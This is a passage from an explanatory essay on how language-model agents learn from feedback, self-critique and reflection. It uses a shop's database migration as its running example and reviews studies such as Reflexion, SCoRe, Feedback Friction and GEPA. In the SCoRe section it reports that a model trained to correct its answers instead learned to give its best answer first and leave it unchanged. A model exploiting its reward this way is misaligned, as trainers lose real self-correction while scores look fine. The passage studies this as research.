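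Real messages are rarely this good. One that names the right step 90% of the time, and otherwise a random wrong one, still provides about 8.5 bits. A more common problem is that a message reports where the program crashed, while the mistake may be hundreds of steps earlier. If the program crashed at step 600, the agent learns only that the mistake is somewhere in the first 600 steps, which provides 0.77 bits. The shop's agent got even less information because nothing crashed.

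### Bad luck and silent failure

The example assumes that some step was at fault, but a project can also fail when every step was sensible. Suppose the shop's agent is trying a new migration method that is equally likely to be good or poor. A good method passes 80% of the time and a poor one 40%. After one failure, the chance that the method is good falls from 50% to 25%. But if the log shows that a server outage stopped the run, and outages are equally likely with either method, the failure is not evidence about the method and the chance should stay at 50%.

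GRPO would still make every step of this attempt less likely, and only many more attempts would average out the damage. A reviewer who reads the log can avoid it immediately. But if the bad luck left no trace in the log, the reviewer is like the agent in Zhang's example, whose record was the same in two different worlds. The best reviewer would then say that one failure is too little evidence. A model told to explain what it did wrong will probably name a mistake anyway.

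The opposite problem occurs when the score misses a fault. Suppose the import cuts off customer names after twenty characters. The checking program tests only monthly totals, so the attempt passes, and outcome-only training makes the faulty import more likely next time. If the import tool printed a warning about shortened names, a reviewer who reads successful attempts as carefully as failed ones can find it in the record. Without a warning, someone has to check the new database to find the fault.

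*Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016) describes a study led by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, which found that US airlines learn well from accidents but ignore too many near misses. Madsen cites research in which pilots or crew made at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. Because nearly all flights land safely, a safe landing provides very little information, whereas errors during the flight are frequent and informative. Flight Safety Foundation (2022) also concludes that an industry that learns only from rare events will not learn often. It recommends studying processes as well as outcomes, and treating an unusual event as a detailed story instead of one data point.

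### When words save attempts

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) analyze mathematically how many attempts written feedback can save in a simplified setting. An agent repeatedly chooses an action and reads a comment on it. Each action has a reward, but the agent never sees it and has to find the best actions from the comments alone. The agent considers many possible descriptions of the task, which the paper calls hypotheses, and one of them is true.

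The guarantees need some assumptions:

- Given a description of the task, the agent can work out how good any action would be.
- The agent can tell whether a comment contradicts a description. It doesn't have to know which description is true.
- The comments are unbiased, so that on average the true description fits them at least as well as any false one.

The paper then measures how hard a task is to learn by its "transfer eluder dimension". This is the length of the longest possible run of attempts in which, before each attempt, two descriptions fit all the comments so far but disagree about how good that attempt would be. If the dimension is small, a few comments are enough to show which actions are good.

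In the paper's main example, the agent must find a solution of $L$ steps with $|\mathcal{S}|$ options at each step, and the reward is 1 only if every step is right. The last column below gives the values of the formulas for ten steps with four options each, ignoring constant factors.

| What the agent learns after an attempt | How the difficulty grows | Four options, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution was right | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert^L$ | 1,048,576 |
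| Which step was the first wrong one | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert L$ | 40 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | $L$ | 10 |
| The whole correct solution | 1 | 1 |

With only the reward, the agent may have to try every combination of actions. If it learns where the first mistake is, it can solve the steps in order, with at most a few tries at each. If it is also told the correct action, it can skip those tries.

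The gap between the first two rows is exponential in the number of steps, but it applies to an agent that starts with no knowledge. A trained language model that gets each step right 90% of the time passes a ten-step task on 35% of its attempts, which gives GRPO plenty of successes to learn from. At a hundred steps, the same model passes about once in 38,000 attempts, and knowing where the first mistake was becomes very valuable again. So the theory applies best to tasks that are long relative to the model's reliability at each step, which are also the tasks the information argument covers.

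Xu, Nie and colleagues also prove a more general result. If the comments let the agent distinguish any two descriptions that imply different rewards, then learning from comments is never harder, by the paper's measure, than learning from the rewards themselves. This guarantee doesn't cover comments unrelated to the reward, and an agent given random text can't learn at all. A task can also be easy even when the measure is high. If the comment states the best action and reveals nothing else about the rewards, the measure is infinite, but the agent can solve the task in one step by following the comment.

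The unbiasedness assumption is the one most likely to fail in practice. If a reviewer keeps blaming the shop's sound import code, a false description of the problem fits the comments better than the true one, and the guarantee no longer applies. (The paper allows for small errors, but a consistent misdiagnosis is not a small error.)

Xu, Nie and colleagues built an algorithm called HELiX to test the theory. A language model writes several hypotheses that fit the comments so far, proposes the best action under each, and scores every action under every hypothesis. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest score under any hypothesis. They tested it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Battleship and Minesweeper, where it generally earned more reward than a version of the model that wrote one hypothesis and acted on it. The lead was large in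 Minesweeper, where gathering information matters most.

These experiments changed only the model's context, not its weights. The theory also counts only attempts, not the computation between them. With $N$ hypotheses, HELiX needs $N^2$ scores before every move, which is worthwhile if an attempt takes two hours but not if it takes a second.

*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) addresses unreliable lessons with TRACE, a method that tests whatever a model extracts from a comment before relying on it. On a recommendation task with at most 20 evaluated outputs, one version of TRACE succeeded 73% of the time, against at most 42% for the prompting methods in the comparison. With 60 outputs, the figures were 86% and at most 48%. When the researchers deliberately corrupted some lessons, TRACE also held up better than a method that accumulated lessons without testing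 them, as long as TRACE had a reliable way to detect false ones. On the shop's project, testing a lesson might take one receipt, but testing a lesson about how to plan a month's work could take another month.

### What debriefs do for people

Researchers who argue that models should reflect on their attempts often compare them to people. There is good evidence that people benefit from one kind of review, the after-action review or debrief, which the US Army has used for decades and hospitals and airlines have adopted. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined the results of 46 samples, with 2,136 people or teams. On average, those who debriefed did better than the comparison groups by 0.67 standard deviations ($d = 0.67$). Without three unusually large results, the effect was 0.54. Studies held a little over three debriefs on average,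 with an average length of 18 minutes.

The paper calls this a 25% improvement, and others repeat the figure, but it seems to mean a gain of 25 percentile points, not 25% more output. If scores follow a bell curve and $d$ is 0.67, the average person who debriefed scores higher than 75% of the comparison group, instead of 50%. The paper's other percentages fit the same conversion. The effect is still large for such a short meeting.

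Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a review as a debrief only if the participants actively worked out the lessons, the purpose was to improve and not to judge, they discussed specific events, and they drew on more than one source of information. The last condition required other team members, an observer, or an objective record such as a video, which excluded keeping a diary or reflecting alone. The studies therefore support reflection combined with outside evidence, but they don't show what a person gains from thinking alone about a failure, which would be the closest human equivalent of self-critique.

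Some conditions seemed to matter, but the evidence for them is weaker. Debriefs with a facilitator had an effect of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for those without, though only two samples were in the second group. The effect also seemed to be larger when the debrief and the measurement concerned the same thing. When teams debriefed about teamwork, the effect was 1.20 on measures of team performance and 0.41 on measures of individual performance. However, the 1.20 includes two of the three outliers, and it falls to 0.55 without them. Video and similar aids made no clear difference, and neither did the length of the session. Studies that used ratings found larger effects (1.07) than those with objective measures (0.58), so some of the benefit may have been in how raters perceived performance. Many of the studies also didn't assign people to groups at random.

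A later meta-analysis of 61 studies by Keiser and Arthur (2021) found a slightly larger average effect of 0.79, according to Muñoz et al. (2022). The Australian Catholic University rates the meta-analysis as fairly low quality because it didn't analyse how much the results varied between studies and its checks for publication bias gave mixed results. Muñoz et al. also cite a review of critical-care settings, in which 16 of 22 studies of technical performance supported after-action reviews.

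It is still unclear whether people need a facilitator. *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, a small randomised pilot study, compared groups that debriefed with and without one. Teamwork scores rose by 1.2 points with a facilitator and 1.4 points without. Participants still rated the facilitated debriefs as more effective, so a review that seems better to the people in it may not teach them more. Because both groups debriefed, the study can't rule out that some of the improvement came from practice alone.

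Most of these debriefs followed simulated tasks, and the studies measured performance soon afterwards on similar work. The studies make it plausible that a short review can improve the next attempt, but they provide little evidence about whether a person can draw lasting, general lessons from one long project.

### How people misread single events

People also draw false lessons from experience, partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, once an outcome is known, that it was easy to foresee. The agent's assumption at step three looks careless to a reviewer who knows that the time zone was wrong. But the agent may also have correctly assumed a currency, a date format and a tax rate in the same hour. Whether it should have checked the time zone depends on how often such assumptions are wrong, which the reviewer can't learn from one failed attempt. If the reviewer concludes that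 the agent should check everything, the extra checks may stretch the next migration to a week.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. An agent that deletes old records before making a backup may look efficient if nothing goes wrong. Superstitious learning credits a result to something that had no part in it. If an engineer happened to restart the server before two successful runs, for example, the company might start requiring restarts. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe how organisations become more likely to use a routine after it is associated with success and less likely after failure. GRPO follows much the same rule, but coincidences like the restart would mostly cancel out over thousands of groups, which can't happen when a reviewer draws a firm lesson from one attempt.

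Organisations often have to learn from very few cases, such as a company's few large acquisitions or an airline's few crashes. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) identifies two ways they do this. One is to experience the event more richly, by collecting more detail and considering more interpretations. The other is to simulate experience, by studying near misses or working through histories that might have happened.

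A richer account of an event uses more of the record, which is the strongest reason for a language model to reflect. But it also produces more possible explanations without adding events to test them on. March and colleagues distinguish reliability (here, that people agree on an interpretation) from validity (that the interpretation is correct). An organisation needs some agreement to act, but its members can agree on a wrong explanation. March and colleagues conclude that none of these methods guarantees valid knowledge or better performance. Similarly, if a model writes ten reflections on one failure and all ten agree, that may only show that the model reasons the same way each time.

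Simulated histories have a similar weakness. A near miss is evidence because it actually happened, but an imagined history comes from what the organisation already believes. By the data-processing inequality, it can't show whether those beliefs are true, though it can usefully show implications that nobody had worked out. For example, an agent that imagines the timestamps in its migration are in New York time could predict that the quiet hours will stay fixed when the clocks change in March, then check the data.

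People can also learn too little from a rare event. According to *Perspective—Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, they notice its peculiarities and outside interference, which makes organisations less likely to learn from it. They also fall back on wishful thinking and earlier beliefs, and their reactions depend most on what those beliefs are and how strongly they hold them. A reviewer who is sure that old systems store UTC may see that the quiet hours fall around eleven at night and conclude that this shop has unusual customers, instead of doubting that belief.

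## Whether a model can find and fix its own mistakes

A language model reviewing its own work often relies on the same assumptions that led to its mistake. To learn from the record of that work, it has to detect that something is wrong, find the step where it went wrong, and fix that step.

In the shop's migration, noticing means seeing that the monthly totals can't be right. Locating means tracing this to the assumption at step three, and repairing means converting the timestamps properly and redoing whatever depended on them. Each of these abilities can exist without the others. The checking program can do only the first. An engineer might spot the wrong assumption at once but not know how to handle the hour that occurs twice when the clocks go back in November. A model might be able to convert New York time correctly but fail to recognize that the timestamps need converting.

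*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding and fixing mistakes separately. The researchers collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. The people who marked them agreed almost perfectly. The best model, GPT-4, identified the right step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, only 53% of the time. But when the researchers supplied the location of the mistake, accuracy rose on all five kinds of puzzle, with little harm to answers that were already right.

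Noticing also requires leaving right answers alone. Suppose a model answers a share $p$ of questions correctly, and a review then fixes a share $f$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of the right ones. Accuracy changes by

$$(1-p)f - ps.$$

At $p = 0.9$, the review has to fix wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones, or it does harm. A better model therefore needs a more careful review to gain anything.

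### Self-critique from 2023 to 2024

Early results looked very good overall, but not in maths. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had a model write a draft, comment on it and revise it, up to four times, with no training or outside help. Scores rose by about 20 points on average over seven tasks. People or automatic judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies 74.6% of the time and its first drafts 25.4% of the time. But GPT-4's maths score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths was that everything looked good, so it rarely went on to look for the error. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, maths scores rose by more than five points.

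Some earlier methods, including Reflexion, which has a model write down lessons for its next attempt, used an answer key to stop revising as soon as an answer was correct. The model therefore didn't have to detect its own mistakes, and a review could never spoil a right answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed how much this outside help mattered by comparing the same kind of review with and without the key.

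| Model and test | First answer | Reviews with the answer key | Two reviews without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |

GPT-4 answered 200 questions per test, so its drop in maths amounts to 13 questions. GPT-3.5's sharp drop on common sense is probably partly due to the instructions, which asked the model to find problems and may have pushed it towards a different multiple-choice option. GPT-4 Turbo lost less under several differently worded instructions, falling from 91.5% in maths to 90% or 91%, but none of the wordings produced a gain.

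Huang and colleagues also objected to the comparisons in earlier work. With nine responses each, a debate among copies of a model scored 83.0% on school maths and a simple majority vote scored 88.2%. On one of Self-Refine's writing tasks, better instructions in the first prompt raised the first draft's score to 81.8%, and self-critique then lowered it to 75.1%.

A year later, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) trained self-correction directly, with a method called SCoRe. The model answers a question, reads an instruction that there might be an error, and answers again, without being told whether its first answer was right. Rewarding only the second answer didn't work, because the model learned to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged, which earns just as much reward in training.

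SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first trains the second answer while a KL penalty holds the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second one,

$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two answers and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The bonus pays the model for turning a wrong answer into a right one and fines it for the reverse.

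On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell 11.2 points between its first and second answers before SCoRe training, and rose 4.4 points after it. Most of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 15.8% of all problems before training and 1.4% after. Corrections of wrong answers rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. In coding, where the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, corrections roughly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%, so the method can also teach a model to fix more of its mistakes. The practical gain in maths was still modest, with SCoRe's second answer scoring 64.4% compared with 61.8% for a model trained in the ordinary way to answer once.

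### Reasoning models and explicit feedback

Newer reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) notes that they already criticize and revise their work there. A model asked to check its answer may therefore have checked it several times already. The 2023 results come from models that committed to an answer much earlier, so they don't measure how well current models find and fix their mistakes.

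In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) tested whether explicit feedback helps more than simply trying again. They gave thirteen open models, some with reasoning modes, up to ten attempts at each problem. On olympiad maths, models scored 43.9% when they retried without feedback, 48.6% with their own written feedback, and 60.5% with feedback from the best outside teacher. On a set of language puzzles, the scores were 12.0%, 12.6% and 21.6%. The researchers picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results, which somewhat inflates the scores for outside teachers. A checker also ended each session at the first right answer, so the experiment tested whether models could locate and repair their mistakes, but not whether they could notice that they had made one.

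Stronger models are better at locating errors. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, gave models a wrong attempt at a logic puzzle or a hard maths problem, along with the correct solution, and asked for a list of errors. GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence within five sentences of a real error in 57% to 67% of attempts. Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model reviewing its own attempts, did so in only 18% to 21%, partly because it often misquoted them. The instructions favoured listing too many errors over missing any, so a model that found a real error may also have listed false ones. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) had already found that models struggle to locate errors even when they can see the solution.

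Finding an error is useful if the model can then fix it. Maniparambil and colleagues took 19 problems that a 32-billion-parameter model had failed in all eight attempts, and let it continue from the sentence its own critique had flagged. It succeeded in 9.3% of these continuations, compared with 4.3% when it restarted from a fixed point with only a general prompt to reconsider. The model had used the correct solution to write its critique, which it wouldn't have when working alone.

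### Finding the faulty step in a long record

The solutions in Tyen and colleagues' test averaged between 5 and 25 steps, depending on the kind of puzzle, but an agent's record can have hundreds. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When benchmark from 184 records of failures by multi-agent systems, in which several language models share a task. One model might browse the web, for example, while another reads files. Three experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Labeling took them 84 hours, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

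GPT-4o identified the agent that made the mistake 53.5% of the time with the best method, and the step where the mistake happened 14.2% of the time with a different method. On the shorter records, which had at most ten steps, random guessing would find the right step 19% of the time, and GPT-4o did worse than that when it read the whole record at once. On records of around a hundred steps, every method's accuracy was close to zero. Using a reasoning model didn't reliably help. When the models went step by step through the records of one hand-built system, OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, found the right step in 13.8% of cases, compared with 7.9% for GPT-4o and 6.9% for DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model.

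One method used a binary search, asking the model which half of the record contained the mistake, then repeating the question on that half. An ordinary binary search can find one bad step among 1,024 in ten runs because each run produces a real result. This method relies on the model's judgment instead, and the search can't recover from a wrong one. If each judgment were right 90% of the time, seven halvings, enough for 128 steps, would end at the right step only 48% of the time.

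*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the newest large test, is harder. It contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, with a median of 48 steps after the decisive mistake. In one, a travel-planning agent recorded a hotel's nightly price as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected the food and activity budget but not the hotel total. The shop's agent could likewise test its import code carefully while the recorded time of every order stayed four or five hours off.

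The best method found the exact step in 24.1% of the runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. On a subset of 200 runs, it found the exact step in 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. It named the right role in 51.1% of the full set, compared with 40.3% for always naming the role most often at fault in that kind of task. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran five existing methods on the older Who&When records with a 2026 model, the methods scored between 30.4% and 36.4%, more than double the best figure from 2025.

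People also disagree about the answer, so 100% is the wrong standard for these scores. When two annotators labelled the same LongRCA run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than twenty steps apart. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports better agreement on its own 486 runs, though agreement was also lower on longer runs. Its annotators reached a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.91 on runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that labelling the decisive step can take a lot of specialist knowledge.

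Part of the difficulty is that a mistake can be undone in many places. *SIRCA* (2026) points out that it is often hard to tell the step that introduced an error from the steps that passed it on by looking only at how each step affects the final outcome. The shop's agent would have passed if it had read the timestamps correctly at step three or shifted every order back just before writing the report, but only the first correction teaches anything about unlabelled timestamps.

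### Corrections that models don't take up

A model can fail to fix a mistake even when the mistake has been correctly diagnosed. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that were told when they were wrong and, for the most part, where. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and often a full solution, explained the error without revealing the final answer. The tested model then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier answers and the feedback in its context. The tests covered three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning.

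The comments helped a great deal. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the 2024 AIME, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. Even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points short on the AIME, which is only about five to seven problems, and 3 to 8 points short on a test of graduate-level science. For the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved, another model judged whether the fault lay in the feedback or in how Claude used it. Depending on the test, it classed 63% to 100% of these failures as "feedback resistance", meaning the comments were sound but Claude failed to apply them.

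Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for why models repeat mistakes after feedback, but the cause remains unknown. Models were no more likely to do so when they had been more confident in their first answer, when the topic was more familiar, or when the problem needed more steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. On multiple-choice tests, models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. Discarding answers that had already failed helped, while adding randomness alone did little, and neither fully solved the problem.

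Some of this apparent resistance to feedback may be an inability to do the task. One test applied the rules of base-16 multiplication to ordinary numbers, and no model scored above 20%. Pointing out a wrong digit doesn't help much if the model can't do the multiplication. This would also explain why Tyen and colleagues found repair so much easier, since their puzzles were simple once the model knew where the mistake was.

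Later work suggests that models can learn to use feedback better. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* trained Gemini 2.5 Flash by reinforcement learning on maths dialogues with a teacher. Although the training covered only maths, it raised the model's scores with teacher feedback from 42% to 56% on language puzzles and from 33.3% to 37.0% on competitive programming. Ordinary training on single answers barely changed either score. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) found that models solved logic grids in fewer rounds when the correction went directly into their earlier answer instead of into a new message.

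The model that does better on the first try isn't always the one that gains more from feedback. Cupiał and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma4-31B on three of their four tests, but Gemma usually gained more from feedback and finished ahead. A developer who wants a model that learns from reviews could easily pick the wrong one by looking at first-try scores.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

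A model that reflects after a failure has one advantage over the models that Huang and colleagues tested without an answer key. It already knows from the score that something went wrong, so its review can't replace a right answer with a wrong one. But it still has to locate the mistake, and at the rates on LongRCA Bench, about seven in ten reflections on a long run would identify the wrong step. Some would miss by only a few steps. The others would be false lessons, written as confidently as the true ones. After the shop's migration, for example, an agent whose real mistake was assuming UTC might write "I should have tested the import code more carefully." That sounds sensible, but an agent that follows this advice will test sound code for an extra hour next time and assume UTC again.

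It also matters whether the model places the mistake too early or too late. *R3L* (Shi, Chen et al., 2026) describes a training method in which the model identifies the turn where an attempt went wrong and restarts from there. If the shop's agent picks step forty, the restart keeps the bad conversion from step three, and better work from step forty onwards won't help unless it undoes that conversion. If it picks step one, it only repeats two steps unnecessarily. An agent that is unsure should therefore restart from an earlier step. R3L trains the model to write diagnoses using only cases where the retry scored higher. This excludes many wrong diagnoses, though a retry can also score higher for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis.

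Pooling diagnoses across many failures averages out some of the wrong ones. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified the agent most often at fault across a whole set of records, though they did poorly on individual records. Pooling works only if the mistakes are scattered, because a model that always overlooks time zones will overlook them in every reflection. A company that has just finished its only month-long project has no set of records to pool, so it has to test the diagnosis before anyone relies on it.

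## Written lessons carried into later attempts

One way to test a diagnosis is to add it to the model's context and let the model try again. The next score gives some evidence of whether the diagnosis helped. Researchers first tried changing only the text, and later methods such as *R3L* also train the weights on the retry.

### Reflexion and the value of another try

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop in which a model attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. The model then reads the record of the attempt and the score, and writes a short reflection. It starts the task over with the reflection in its context, and the loop repeats until an attempt passes or the model runs out of tries. The loop usually keeps only the last one to three reflections.

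In one example, the model had to examine a mug under a desk lamp in a simulated house. It picked up the mug at the first desk, carried it to the second, and tried twice to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. Its reflection noted that the lamp was on the first desk, and the second attempt succeeded in three actions. The useful part of that reflection was the lamp's location, which wouldn't help in another house.

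With reflections, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks within 12 attempts at each, while an agent that restarted without them stopped improving after six or seven. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Reflexion scored 91%, compared with 80% for a single answer from GPT-4. The coding agent had no access to the official tests, so it wrote its own, and its results depended heavily on their quality. On a second set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, and Reflexion scored 77%, below the 80% for GPT-4 alone.

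Shinn and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately on 50 hard problems in Rust, another programming language. GPT-4 alone scored 60%. Adding reflections without tests lowered this to 52%, adding tests without reflections left it at 60%, and adding both raised it to 68%. Each eight-point change is only four problems, but the pattern fits the earlier evidence that models need outside help to notice their mistakes.

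A model that gets several tries will solve more tasks even if it learns nothing. If each try has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in six tries is $1 - 0.8^6$, or about 74%. A model that writes reflections should therefore be compared with one that gets the same number of tries without them. Shinn and colleagues made this comparison on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Retrying without reflections solved none of the questions the model had failed, which made reflection seem necessary.

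*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o mini and got a very different result. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the model scored 36% on its first try. After five tries, it reached 50% without reflections and 49% with them. On the 134 household tasks, it reached 74.6% without reflections and 76.1% with them after six tries, a difference of two tasks.

Their main experiment used three newer models on two sets of computer tasks. MiniWoB consists of small jobs on web pages, and in WebShop the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description. Every method started from the same first attempt and had six attempts in total.

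| Model and tasks | Plain retry | Reflexion | VEX² |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniWoB | 87.3% | 88.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, MiniWoB | 82.5% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, MiniWoB | 82.5% | 81.2% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, WebShop | 45% | 51% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, WebShop | 39% | 55% | 56% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX, WebShop | 50% | 46% | 58% |

Reflexion did better than plain retrying in four of the six settings and worse in the other two. GPT-5.4 nano's 16-point gain is well outside the margin of error. In 2023, Shinn and colleagues stopped testing on WebShop after four rounds because reflections weren't helping, so at least some newer models seem to use reflections better.

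Reflections can mislead an agent because the record of a failed attempt rarely shows how to fix it. In one WebShop case, the reflection misled the agent for five more attempts, while an agent retrying without the reflection happened to look at a different product and succeeded at once. Bai and colleagues tested this by hiding the reflections before some retries. When they did so a quarter of the time, the score on the household tasks rose from 76.1% to 81.3%.

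They also found that different amounts of hiding helped with different tasks. The best of five schedules solved 33 of the 58 household tasks that the first attempt had failed, and all five together solved 49. The higher combined total is only limited evidence for this finding, because five runs of any one method would also solve more tasks together than the best single run.

Their own method, VEX² in the table, has a model list several possible strategies after each failure and divide the remaining tries among them. After failing to buy a make-up foundation, with five tries left, the model assigned three to a different product, two to rechecking the options for the current one, and none to repeating the same purchase. The next try succeeded. VEX² did better than plain retrying in all six settings, though for GLM-4.7-FlashX the difference could be due to chance.

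### Rewriting the instructions: GEPA

The shop needs its records moved only once. A lesson from that project is worth much more if it also helps with other migrations, so it has to go into instructions that the model reads before every task of that kind. GEPA, a method from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, searches for such instructions. It starts with a simple prompt and a set of training tasks, part of which it reserves for validation, and then repeats these steps:

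1. Choose one of the prompts found so far as the parent.
2. Run it on a small batch of three tasks and collect the full records, the scores, and any text from the evaluator, such as compiler errors or a list of requirements that the answer missed.
3. Show all this to a model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks. If the average score doesn't rise, discard it.
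5. If it does rise, score the new prompt on all the validation tasks and add it to the collection.

When the allowance of attempts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the validation tasks. (If a system uses several prompts, for example one for searching and one for summarizing, each round rewrites one of them.)

To choose a parent, GEPA records which prompts score best on each validation task. It drops any prompt that another one matches on every task and beats on at least one, then draws a parent from the rest. If prompt A is best on 60 tasks, B on 30 and C on 10, their chances of being drawn are 60%, 30% and 10%. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore still be chosen if it handles something the others don't, such as unlabelled timestamps. If the search always builds on the best prompt, it tends to get stuck after one good idea. In a comparison on four sets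 of tasks, GEPA's rule gained 12.4 points on average, while always choosing the best prompt gained 6.1.

For HotpotQA, one of the starting prompts was only an instruction to write a new search query from a question and a summary of the first search results. GEPA's version is about a page long. It explains that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question is about, and that the second should look for what is still missing instead of rephrasing the question. In one of its examples, the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region.

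Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights. They gave GRPO 24,000 training attempts for each set of tasks.

| Tasks | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
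| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored 6 points higher than GRPO on average and 19 points higher on HotpotQA, which appears in the paper's summary as "up to 20%". The claim of up to 35 times fewer attempts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. Over whole runs, GEPA used about a sixth as many attempts as GRPO. Most of GEPA's attempts only checked prompts on the validation tasks. Counting only the attempts that a model reflected on, GEPA needed between 79 and 737 to find its best prompts.

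### What the comparison with GRPO leaves open

GRPO may have done badly here because of how Agrawal and colleagues ran it. They trained a LoRA add-on for 500 steps with only four tasks per step, and tuned the main settings by hand. GRPO gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, which looks more like a weak training run than the limit of the method. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from about 220 times as many attempts. However, Agrawal and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained all the weights, though only on a simplified version of HoVer.

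The two methods also received different information. On HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's evaluator listed the relevant documents that the system had not yet found, while GRPO got only a score. The comparison supports the case for rich feedback, but it doesn't show that lessons should be stored in a prompt, because a method that trained the weights on the same feedback might have done as well or better.

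The starting prompts were also very short. Some of GEPA's gain probably comes from instructions that a competent engineer would have written on the first day, and GRPO trained without them. On AIME 2025, where the model needs skill at maths more than an explanation of the task, GRPO won by 6 points. (With 30 problems and five tries at each, that is still a small test.)

Counting attempts also leaves out some of the computing. GEPA has to generate reflections, and a longer prompt slightly increases the computing needed for every later use of the model, while GRPO has to update the weights. If each attempt takes two hours, however, this extra computing is small compared with the attempts themselves. GEPA's average of 3,936 attempts would take about 7,900 hours of agent time, and GRPO's 24,000 would take 48,000 hours. GEPA would be much cheaper but still far too expensive for one shop.

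Unlike lessons stored in weights, lessons written as text can be used by another model. Prompts that GEPA developed for Qwen3-8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 mini, a different company's model, from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts developed for GPT-4.1 mini itself raised the score to 65.2.

### Which evidence makes a reflection useful

GEPA's reflections draw on what happened in three randomly chosen tasks. *What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) kept a similar search fixed and varied what the model saw when it rewrote the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B did the tasks and wrote the reflections, for 20 rounds on each of five datasets. In each round it wrote five new prompts, and most strategies first tested each one on three examples.

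One dataset, LiveBench-Math, has a large effect on the averages, so the last column gives the average gain on the other four.

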